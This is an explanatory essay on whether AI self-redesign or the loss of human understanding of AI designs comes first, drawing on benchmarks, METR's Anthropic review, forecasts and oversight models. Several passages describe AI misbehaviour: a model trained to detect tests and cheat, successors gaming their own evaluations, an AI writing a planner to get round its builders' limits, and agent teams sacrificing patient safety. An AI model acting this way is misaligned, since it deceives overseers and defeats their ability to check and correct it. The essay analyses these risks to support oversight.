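In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure the experimental part of taste separately from coding skill. The model being tested describes experiments in words, and the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, always writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the results. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time. The eight tasks include choosing pre-training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments, and used the best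 human attempt on each task as the standard.

Each model's score is a compute multiplier, but for experiments instead of training. A model that reaches the expert's result in half the chip time has a multiplier of 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 is probably more efficient than the best expert attempts, though possibly only slightly.

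The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout both periods.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 1.00 after 40 hours, and a model reaches 1.00 after 20 hours and then slowly improves to 1.05. The model is twice as efficient, but its result is only 5% better. Progress on a research problem often slows down toward the end, so a small gain in quality can correspond to a large saving in time. Which threshold comes first depends partly on whether efficiency or the quality of final results limits an AI working alone. Efficiency helps a laboratory that is short of chips, but an AI that has to find improvements nobody else can find needs better final results.

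TasteVal also did not require the models to choose which question was worth investigating, train a new generation of AI or decide how to alter their own system, according to Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026).

Another benchmark, TASTE, covers some of that ground. Anthropic built it from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time, which gives a standard to compare models with.

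Even a high score on TASTE would not prove that a model has good judgment, because TASTE measures agreement with researchers, whose preferences may be wrong. A model with better judgment than theirs would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them. TasteVal is better evidence because it is based on the results of experiments. However, it shows only that the best models can run an investigation well once somebody has set the question. It is still unclear how well they would choose the question themselves.

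### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up a real company. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It published the result on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

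METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2.

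The finding on autonomy matters more for the order of the thresholds than the 1.9 figure does. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, not by making fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw some signs that such contributions will play a larger role soon. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's conclusion as saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

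A laboratory can move two or five times as fast without crossing the self-modification threshold, as long as people supply the essential ideas or choose the changes. But the faster pace gives people more to understand. If the same engineers have to follow two years' worth of changes every year, they will probably find it harder to keep up. METR's headline number is therefore evidence about both thresholds, though most readers treated it as evidence only about self-improvement.

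METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. But it says it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially harmful and would help others go faster. But outsiders would need that information to tell whether Claude is supplying ideas or only carrying them out.

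METR has some independence from Anthropic. It takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It has also criticized Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the company's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration. These are reasons to take METR's conclusions seriously, but they are still one organization's judgment of evidence that almost nobody else has seen.

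### Forecasts and the events they describe

The forecasts below give dates or probabilities for AI that improves itself. They come from Clark, from Jaffe and Sherburn, from METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), from NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) and from *Quickly, There's No Time* in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

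| Date | Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Experts in METR's pilot study | AI progress becomes three times as fast by 2029 | 20% |
| August 2025 | Superforecasters in the same study | The same | 8% |
| May 2026 | Clark | A leading model can train its own successor autonomously | 30% for 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| October 2026 | Clark, as NDTV reports | Full recursive self-improvement becomes possible | More likely in 2027 than in 2028 |
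| October 2026 | An existing forecasting model with the TasteVal trend added | Artificial superintelligence arrives | Median of late 2028, instead of mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Mowshowitz | An AI can fully automate AI research | Somewhat under 50% for 2027 |

These rows describe different events, so we cannot simply average their dates. AI progress could triple in speed while people still make every important choice. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably arrive some time after an AI can replace AI researchers. Clark's event is closest to the self-modification threshold, but an AI might train a better successor without a new design, by following a human-written recipe with more data and chips. Clark argued in May that all the pieces were in place to automate the engineering of today's AI systems, but was less sure about automating the research.

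Much of the disagreement about dates is over how much originality AI research needs. Clark and Anthropic both argue that it needs little. Researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, come years apart. On this view, an AI that is competent and tireless but unoriginal could keep improving its successors, although Clark expects it to be slower than one with new ideas.

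Even so, Clark said the need for creativity was why he did not expect the event in 2027. He changed his mind in October because of TasteVal and AI breakthroughs in mathematics that looked creative to him. TasteVal seems the weaker reason, since its models worked on problems that somebody else had chosen. The mathematics bears more directly on whether AI can have original ideas, but a proof is much easier to check than a training method.

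Forecast timelines shortened again after METR's November report. Zvi Mowshowitz, who was reacting to new estimates from the AI Futures Project, considers that forecasting group too confident about 2027. His post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This kind of extrapolation assumes that AI will master the last and hardest tasks as steadily as it mastered the easier ones.

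No one seems to have published a forecast of the understanding threshold. Clark comes closest, warning that as AI contributes more of the research agenda for its own training, people may end up with very different training methods and no good intuitions about them, but he gives no date or probability.

One reason for the gap is probably that there is no agreed way to tell when people can no longer understand AI designs, whereas a new model that an AI trained by itself would be fairly easy to recognize. But forecasters could work with a more specific question, such as how likely it is that by the end of 2028, engineers at a leading laboratory will do no better than outside experts at predicting the effect of changes to their own training code. The laboratory would have to run the test and publish the result.

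### Two clocks

One of the thresholds has no forecast, so nobody can calculate a serious probability for which comes first. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers can still show how such a probability changes with its inputs.

Suppose AI becomes able to redesign itself at one random time, and people stop understanding the written design at another. Each event has a constant monthly chance of happening until it happens, and neither affects the other. The median time until AI can redesign itself is two years, which means there is a 50% chance of it happening within two years. The median time until people stop understanding the design is four years.

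A clock with half the median has twice the chance of ringing in any given month. Whenever the first ring comes, it is therefore twice as likely to come from the redesign clock. The probability that AI can redesign itself first is

(1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

The two-year median is roughly what Clark's May forecast of a 60% chance over about 2.7 years implies, if the chance per month is constant. The four-year figure for the other clock is made up.

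If the median time is two years for AI that can redesign itself and four years for AI designs that people cannot understand, the designs still come first one time in three. The order is much less certain than someone who hears only the two medians may assume.

The least realistic assumption is that the clocks are independent. If AI takes over more of the design work, it comes closer to doing all of it, and people also write and study less of the design themselves. This shared cause can affect which threshold comes first.

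| Effect of AI taking over design work | AI can redesign itself first | People stop understanding first | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Both clocks run three times as fast | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| The redesign clock runs twice as fast, the understanding clock six times | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| The redesign clock runs twice as fast, the understanding clock half as fast | 89% | 11% | 0% |
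| Some events ring both clocks together | 60% | 20% | 20% |

If the shared cause speeds up progress toward both thresholds equally, both arrive sooner but the odds of which comes first stay the same. In the third row, the order reverses because people lose track of the design much faster than AI gains independence. They stop writing code long before the AI can choose its own goals. The fourth row covers the opposite case, in which AI also explains its designs well enough to slow the loss of understanding.

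These rows assume that AI takes over the design work immediately. If the change in the third row came after one year instead, there would be about a 41% chance that one of the thresholds had already been reached, and the original two-to-one odds would apply to which one it was. The overall probability that AI can redesign itself first would be about 51%.

In the last row, the medians are still two and four years, but half of the chance of crossing the understanding threshold comes from events that cross both thresholds at once. For example, a new model might be good enough to work without people and also produce designs that nobody can follow. The redesign threshold now comes first 60% of the time, the understanding threshold comes first 20% of the time, and the two are crossed together in the remaining 20%.

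The probability that one threshold comes first depends more on how progress toward each affects the other than on the exact median estimates of when each will be crossed. The chance of crossing either threshold in a given year is also unlikely to stay constant, since each new model changes the odds. And people can regain their understanding of a design by studying or simplifying it, which can restart the wait for designs that people cannot understand.

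To replace the invented numbers, a laboratory could record every quarter what share of adopted changes AI both proposed and chose, and how well its engineers do on the four tests of understanding. If the share rises while the engineers' results hold steady, the laboratory is on course to reach self-redesign first. If the results fall while people still choose most changes, it is on course to reach designs that people cannot understand first. Comparing several laboratories would also show whether the two measures tend to change together.

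### Where estimates go wrong

The easiest way to get the order wrong is to change definitions partway through the estimate. Today Headline's *AI that can modify and improve its own code is here* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". He was describing researchers who use AI to develop better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Clark uses "recursive self-improvement" only for AI that trains its successor without people. A reader who combines Altman's date with Clark's definition would conclude that AI crossed the self-modification threshold in 2025.

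A shift in how a source defines the threshold can be harder to spot. Clark's May essay describes the event in one place as an AI "powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", and in another as a leading model that can train one. He also expects somebody to demonstrate the whole process with a smaller model first, within a year or two. These milestones could be years apart. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, repeats a figure from the critic Nathan Calvin that Claude leads 26% of AI development tasks. Whether that is close to self-modification depends on whether "leading" a task means choosing it or only managing the work.

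Whether people can understand an AI's design depends on the written design, including the training code, but people often judge it by the opaque weights. Someone might argue that because nobody understands AI, and AI cannot yet redesign itself, people must have stopped understanding the training code first. The weights support the claim that nobody understands AI, but they don't show that people no longer understand the code.

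Self-reports cause a different kind of error. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic researchers estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI, and the median estimate was about four times as much. By October, in informal polls, staff who used the best internal model put the figure at about 12 times. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person's speedup is not the same as the company's.

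The second reason could explain most of the difference between 12 and METR's own estimate of about 2. Suppose half the time needed to improve a model goes into work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half into waiting for training runs, which AI does not speed up. The whole process then takes 54% as long as before, so it is only about 1.85 times as fast.

People can also be wrong about their own speed. In a trial with data from the first half of 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer on their tasks when they used AI (METR, 2026). METR started a new trial with newer tools in August 2025, but it no longer trusts the results. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those who benefit most from it were probably the most likely to refuse. The 20% figure is therefore out of date, and the best method for updating it no longer gives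 reliable results.

Surveys are easier to run but harder to interpret. In one by METR (2026), the median respondents said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable but three times as fast, so a company that asks only about speed will get the larger number. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

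Measuring output instead of asking people does not fully solve the problem. Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to infer from the growth in code per engineer at Anthropic that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with this inference, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025.

The last common error is to generalize from work that is easy to verify. A program can check whether training code runs faster, so an AI can try hundreds of versions and keep the best. An AI can do the same with the index behind METR's estimate of 1.9, which is one reason METR gives for thinking the estimate might be too high. Jaffe and Sherburn also designed their tasks to give quick, clear feedback. Most of the evidence for rapid progress toward self-modification therefore comes from the kind of work AI does best.

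Building a successor requires judgments that take months to check, such as whether a change that helps a small model will also help a large one, or whether a model with a higher score has become worse at something else. An AI that is excellent at quick experiments may be ordinary at these judgments, in which case it would be able to work alone later than the benchmarks suggest. A laboratory could test this by having the AI and its engineers each write down, before a full-size training run, which of twenty small-scale improvements will still help. Each run would give only one set of answers, so it would take several generations of models to learn who predicts better.

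## How many researchers each order calls for

The two orders seem to call for opposite hiring plans. If people stop understanding the written design while AI still depends on them for ideas and choices, laboratories seem to need larger teams of specialists who each know part of the design. If AI can first produce better successors without human ideas or choices, laboratories seem to need fewer people, mostly to set goals and check results. Both predictions depend heavily on how much of the checking people still do.

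### Dividing a design among specialists

People can jointly understand a design that no single person can hold in mind. The understanding threshold uses a joint standard, and so do Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They require somebody responsible to understand each key aspect of a piece of research, but they do not expect one person to answer for all of it. A team that has fallen behind can therefore catch up by adding people, as long as the problem is the amount of work. Bodkin and colleagues think it will be at first, and warn that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything beyond experts' understanding.

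Suppose one engineer can keep up with 5,000 lines of frequently changing training code, and 20 engineers with 100,000. If AI doubles the amount of code every year, the laboratory needs 40 engineers after one year and 640 after five.

Larger teams also have more to coordinate. Twenty people form 190 pairs who may need to consult each other, and 40 people form 780. Because parts of the design interact, the team also needs some generalists who study how they fit together. One specialist may understand how the training code weights rare examples and another how it sets the step size, while neither can predict what happens when both change.

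Adding specialists helps less when nobody anywhere knows why a part works. The laboratory then needs researchers who can find out by experiment, for instance by removing pieces of the sixty-line change one at a time. A few good experimenters may help more than a hundred reviewers who can confirm that the code runs.

### Amdahl's law

If AI takes over the inventing, the work that stays slow increasingly limits the overall speed. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this effect for computers in 1967. If AI makes eight hours of a ten-hour project go ten times faster, those eight hours shrink to 48 minutes. The other two hours stay the same, so the project takes 2.8 hours and is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, those two hours would remain, so the project could never go more than five times faster.

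The general formula is

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. When p is small, even a huge improvement achieves little. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which discusses chip design, gives the example of a step that takes 20% of the time. Making that step 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by only 23.5%.

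Amdahl's law also affects whom a laboratory should hire. The two slow hours were a fifth of the original project, but they are 71% of the faster one. If they consist of checks that five people can do at the same time, the checks take 24 minutes and the whole project takes 1.2 hours. That is more than eight times as fast as the original, which speeding up the AI's part alone could not have achieved. A laboratory whose AI does most of the inventing may therefore need more checkers, even though it needs fewer inventors.

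The formula assumes that each step waits for the one before it. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that the length of a real project depends instead on its longest chain of dependent steps and on when people are available. The formula also treats each part's share of the work as fixed. If the slow part falls from a fifth of the original work to a tenth, the ceiling rises from five to ten.

Researchers disagree about how much the remaining human work will slow AI research. In the economic model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the share of tasks that only people can do may shrink too slowly, in which case those tasks set the pace of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites indirect evidence that such tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough, but it also says that nobody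 has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's engineers each merge about eight times as much code as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Amdahl's law is another reason to expect a smaller gain. If writing code was half of an engineer's work and became eight times as fast, while the other half took as long as before, the whole job would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

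Eight times as much code also means eight times as much to read. If a team of ten engineers used to spend a fifth of its time on review, that equaled two full-time reviewers. At the same reading speed, the team would now need 16 full-time reviewers. It would have to hire people, read less carefully or leave some of the reading to AI.

Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck. The company also has far more new ideas, tools and simulations than it can pursue, so its people spend more of their time choosing among them. People on other software projects report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% said that more code changes have needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

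### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 *pull requests*, or proposed code changes, at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set the goal of using AI to double engineers' output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month.

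To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. They then subtracted the change in output over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Average output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, but in their main estimate the researchers attribute only a 1.46-fold increase to AI. That figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

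The company's total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the nature of review changed.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

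The company would have needed about twice as many reviewers to keep the load per reviewer constant, but it relied on automation instead. This is evidence against the prediction that people will build much larger teams to handle a large increase in AI-written code. They may also review less of the code.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, so there was no sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues caution that reversals miss many defects and reveal little about how easy the code will be to maintain. Reversals also do not show whether the developers still understood their code. Engineers learn about one another's work partly through review. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

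The company was also an unusually favorable case because it had many new projects and didn't limit spending on AI tools. When developers adopted AI for code, their output rose by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older projects, which was not statistically significant. A laboratory with a large, old codebase may find it harder to do without people who know that code.

### Fewer people or more work

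Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, used a simple model to work out how AI changes the best size for a team:

time = cE/n + (β + γτ)n

Here n is the number of people, E is the size of the task, and c is the human effort that each unit of work requires. The constant β is the cost of coordinating with each extra person. AI agents make each person τ times as productive, and γ reflects the cost of fitting all that output together. Adding people divides the work among more of them but increases the cost of coordination, and the fastest team has

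n = √(cE ÷ (β + γτ))

With Liang's numbers, the best team shrinks from 100 people without AI to 18 with agents that make each person ten times as productive. Most of the reduction comes from having less human work to divide, and the rest comes from the difficulty of combining everyone's larger output. Although the human work falls to a tenth, the time needed for ordinary coordination would still keep the project at about 32% of its original length, and combining the larger output raises that to 55%.

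The numbers are assumptions and apply only if the team's workload stays the same. If the team of 18 took on eight times as much work, its best size would rise to about 52. AI that can redesign itself would therefore reduce the number of people needed for each improvement, but a laboratory that pursued many more improvements might not get smaller.

### Hall's community of researchers

The laboratory also needs enough AI researchers, and perhaps enough variety among them. In 2007, Hall asked whether there is a level of ability at which a learning machine can improve itself without limit. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build a chimpanzee-level AI. Learning programs such as AM and EURISKO had also stalled. One explanation is that a fast learner needs strong assumptions about what it will find, and if those assumptions are wrong, they can stop it from learning more.

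Hall thought unlimited self-improvement would take a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, because the members of a community have different assumptions. Occasionally one of them works against the whole field and turns out to be right, as Alfred Wegener did with continental drift. Hall also suspected the average human mind falls just short of the ability to improve without limit. Because a community of scientist-level AIs would have to exist first, he expected a slower takeoff than other writers did.

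The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's 2021 New Yorker essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" questions the idea that programs will design better and better versions of themselves without end, according to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

In a 1950 estimate that Hall quotes, Alan Turing thought that about sixty programmers working for fifty years might write a program as capable as an adult mind. That is about 3,000 programmer-years, so an AI equal to one programmer would finish only about a thirtieth of the work in a century.

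Turing suggested a shortcut: write a simpler "child machine" and teach it. Hall estimated that teaching would take less than 1% of the effort. Modern developers do something similar when they write a training program that sets the weights, so the number of lines one AI can write is a poor guide to whether it could build a successor.

The amount of work is not a lasting obstacle, because a laboratory can copy an AI. Three thousand copies could do 3,000 years of work in one year, if the work divides well and the laboratory has enough chips. A single fast AI could also simulate a team by playing each member in turn. Hall accepted this, writing that anyone who can build a human-level machine can build one that emulates the scientific community.

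However, copies may not supply the variety that Hall's argument depends on. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of success. With twenty independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. If all twenty use the same approach and so succeed or fail together, the chance is still 10%.

*ResearchGym* (2026) tested AI agents on real research problems and found that they tended to use the same approach. One problem was how to train a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones. In more than 20 runs, every method combined a small set of additional weights with a penalty for changing whatever mattered most for earlier tasks. The methods had different names but differed only slightly. The instructions strongly encouraged the agents to propose many ideas or search the literature, but they rarely did.

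This lack of variety probably makes agents worse at research. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites evidence that the diversity of an agent's ideas predicts how well it does on research tasks. Mixed teams may help a little. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a virtual scientific community whose ideas scored 5.24 for novelty, compared with 4.94 for a single agent. But it also reports that language models' ideas tend to cluster, which adding more agents may not fix.

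The evidence supports Hall's emphasis on variety, but it does not show that AI could never provide that variety. Twenty students with the same textbooks might also converge on one method. For more variety, a laboratory could combine models from different companies, train them on different data or require each agent to try a different approach. It could also bring in people for their unusual ideas. But if progress stopped without those people, the laboratory's AI would not yet have crossed the self-modification threshold.

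### Teams of agents that check less

A community of AI researchers must also check its own work, and adding agents can make the checking worse. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents, all running on the same Claude model, in which one agent managed eight programmers.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000. The researchers had made it impossible to meet both goals, so they could see which one the agents sacrificed.

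With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did, by 59 percentage points. With Opus 4.7, the gap was 36 points, and with two less capable models it was about five points or less. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points.

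Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to *diffusion of responsibility*, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help when other people are present. Each programmer agent concentrated on its own part, and the teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it missed sick patients and try to fix it. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviors, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 points to 4 across the models. On the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

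Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped in some cases. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. Having this safety lead made the team behave more like a single agent. The document didn't lead to more testing but seems to have made the agents more cautious.

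The study covered only Claude models, and none of its tasks was AI research. Still, human specialists may have the same weakness, since the idea of diffused responsibility comes from research on people. If twenty engineers each understand part of the training code, the laboratory should make someone responsible for testing how the whole behaves.

### The roles left to people

| Work | People stop understanding the design first | AI can redesign itself first |
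|---|---|---|
| **New ideas** | People still supply essential ideas or choose among those of AI. | AI can supply them, and people set the goals. |
| **Understanding** | Specialists study the parts, generalists study how they interact, and experimenters find out why they work. | Engineers keep up with a design they can still explain. |
| **Checking** | People check effects they cannot fully explain. | People write tests, inspect a sample of changes and investigate surprises. |

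Some of the work in the right-hand column has already begun. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's development work. Under the definition that Bodkin and colleagues quote, this means Claude completes most of each task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. If AI becomes able to build its own successors, Anthropic expects people to shift most of their effort to overseeing and verifying the work of a growing "virtual lab".

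The number of engineers needed depends on how much they check. Suppose AI adopts 1,000 changes a week and an engineer can properly check ten. Checking everything requires 100 engineers, while checking a random 50 changes requires five. If 5% of the changes have a certain kind of fault, the five engineers have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one example each week. If only one change in a thousand has the fault, their chance is about 5%. A small team can therefore find common problems but will usually miss rare ones, which may be the most dangerous.

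Whichever comes first, a laboratory needs people who know its code well enough to notice when something is wrong, and engineers have traditionally learned this by writing code. One Anthropic employee reported not having written any for about five months. A laboratory that expects to need people who can check code well in a few years may have to keep assigning its junior engineers some changes to make by hand, even when AI would be faster.

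## What oversight each order leaves possible

Reviewing code is only one part of oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research and development (R&D) as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. Crossing the understanding threshold threatens the first of these. People who can no longer explain the written design can still make decisions about it, but with less information.

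Development stalls whenever people stop contributing to it, but once a laboratory has AI that can redesign itself, development may continue without them until somebody stops it.

### The sixty-line change under four conditions

The table shows what people can still do in each of the four conditions an AI project can be in.

| What people can do | Understood, AI cannot redesign itself | Not understood, AI cannot redesign itself | Understood, AI can redesign itself | Not understood, AI can redesign itself |
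|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Read the design** | Yes | They can read the code but not explain it | Yes, if they keep up | They can read some of the code but not explain it |
| **Predict changes** | Yes | Poorly | Yes, for changes they have time to study | Poorly |
| **Test behavior** | At length | At length | Until the next version arrives | Until the next version arrives |
| **Approve each version** | For reasons they can state | On test results alone | For reasons they can state, if the AI has to wait | On test results alone, if the AI has to wait |
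| **Restrict which parts may change** | Yes | Yes, without knowing all the effects | Yes, if the AI cannot edit the controls | Yes, with both of these limits |
| **Stop the process** | By doing nothing | By doing nothing | By stepping in | By stepping in, perhaps without a clear warning |

Suppose the sixty-line change makes rare examples count double in training, and a few thousand of those examples are records of programs that cheat, for instance by detecting a test and printing the expected answer. A model trained with the change gets a better score but also cheats more often on long tasks.

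If people understand the design and the AI cannot redesign itself, an engineer can work out that a design change will make the model learn more from all rare examples, good or bad. She looks through those examples, finds the cheating records and removes them before anyone makes the change.

Engineers who do not understand the design see only that the score went up, so they have no reason to look for those records. But as long as the AI cannot redesign itself, the model stays the same until people replace it, so testers can spend months giving it long tasks. If they catch it cheating, they can withdraw it and remove pieces of the change until the cheating stops.

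An AI that can redesign itself might adopt the change on Monday along with 200 others. Any engineer who understood the sixty lines could spot the problem, but a team that reads one change in twenty has a 95% chance of not reading this one. By the time someone notices the cheating, a successor trained with the change may be testing the next changes, and it may cheat on those tests too. The engineers can still trace the fault and repair it. They could also have let the AI adopt changes that only speed up training, while holding back any that alter what the model learns.

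When people do not understand the design and the AI can redesign itself, nobody expects a fault, and each model is replaced before people can test it thoroughly. The successors keep scoring well on tests, partly because they cheat. People can shut down the computers without understanding the training code, but they see no reason to while the scores are good. If they do shut them down, they have to choose an earlier version to restore without knowing when the cheating began.

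The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* warns of this last condition, suggesting that an AI that continuously rewrites its algorithms may end up with a "mathematically illegible" architecture that its operators cannot understand, monitor or influence. That goes too far, because people can limit what a system has access to even if they can't read its design. The article also predicts that development will become instantaneous, which is hard to reconcile with training runs that last for weeks. The gaps between those runs are natural points to stop and check the system.

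### Known algorithms and no self-improvement

Some researchers have considered deliberately building powerful AI from algorithms people understand and keeping it from extensively modifying itself. They call this a *known-algorithm non-self-improving* (KANSI) design. Its advantage comes from something else, such as far more computing power.

The usual example is an AI that can solve protein folding and design nanotechnology by running algorithms similar to deep learning on a computing cluster the size of Google's or Amazon's. Its builders continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is working on.

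An AI that never redesigns itself would simplify several safety problems. One is *reflective stability*, or whether an AI keeps its goals when it changes itself. Such an AI would mostly avoid this problem, which Salib's paper-clip maker faced when it considered building a successor.

*Ontology identification* means finding the parts of an AI's internal picture of the world that correspond to things people care about. To make an AI protect patients, for example, its builders may need to find whatever it uses to represent a patient. If the AI later reorganizes how it represents the world, the builders have to find that representation again. Keeping a dangerous ability out of a system is also easier if the system cannot add abilities to itself.

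A KANSI system goes without whatever ability it could have gained by improving itself. Nobody knows how much that is, so nobody knows whether such a system could be the first to reach a decisive level of ability. METR attributes most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI, which suggests that a laboratory would lose a lot by giving up all AI help with research. But the KANSI proposal might allow AI help that people direct.

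Developers who set out to build a KANSI system may not end up with one. People cannot rewrite their own brains, but they invented calculators to do arithmetic differently from the way brains do it. Similarly, an AI that cannot edit its own code might write a separate planning program and consult it before every decision, which would give it a component its builders did not design. The builders could watch for this constantly and still miss some cases. A more lasting solution would be *corrigibility*, meaning that an AI accepts correction and does not work around the limits people set, but researchers do not yet know how to guarantee it.

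A current language model has a known algorithm if that means its training algorithm, which people can read, and the proposal's own example uses algorithms like deep learning. But the procedures the model uses to solve problems are in its weights, which researchers can explain only in part. The builders of a KANSI system are supposed to monitor its processes as well as its answers, and nobody can do that for a whole large model. Fixed weights help a little with ontology identification, because a concept that researchers have found stays where it is until the next model.

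A released model with fixed weights also does not improve itself. However, Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and Anthropic uses Claude to develop its successors. A chatbot therefore comes fairly close to the proposal if nobody uses it for AI development, but not if laboratories use it to build new models.

A laboratory that finds a complete ban too restrictive could instead list the parts that AI may change. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) sorts kinds of self-improvement by which parts change. Ordinary training changes only the weights. A model that learns from its own output also changes its training data, and one that scores its own answers changes its objective as well. Other systems alter the architecture or the code. Full recursive self-improvement changes all five parts.

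Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, note that AI-generated training data and AI judges are already standard in leading models. A rule against every kind of self-improvement would forbid these common practices. Requiring human approval of AI-written changes to the architecture and training code would be easier to adopt, and it would cover the sixty-line change.

### Time to test or the ability to repair

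If people stop understanding the written design before AI can redesign itself, they still have a fixed system to test. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they knew from long experience what it does. Testing can likewise show what a model does. If the model cheats on one task in a thousand, testers who run 3,000 independent tasks have about a 95% chance of seeing it cheat at least once. If a new version replaces it after 300 tasks, the chance is only about 26%.

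This is probably the best argument that losing understanding first is safer. It also doesn't depend on anyone's restraint, because an AI that needs human ideas cannot get far ahead of the people who supply them.

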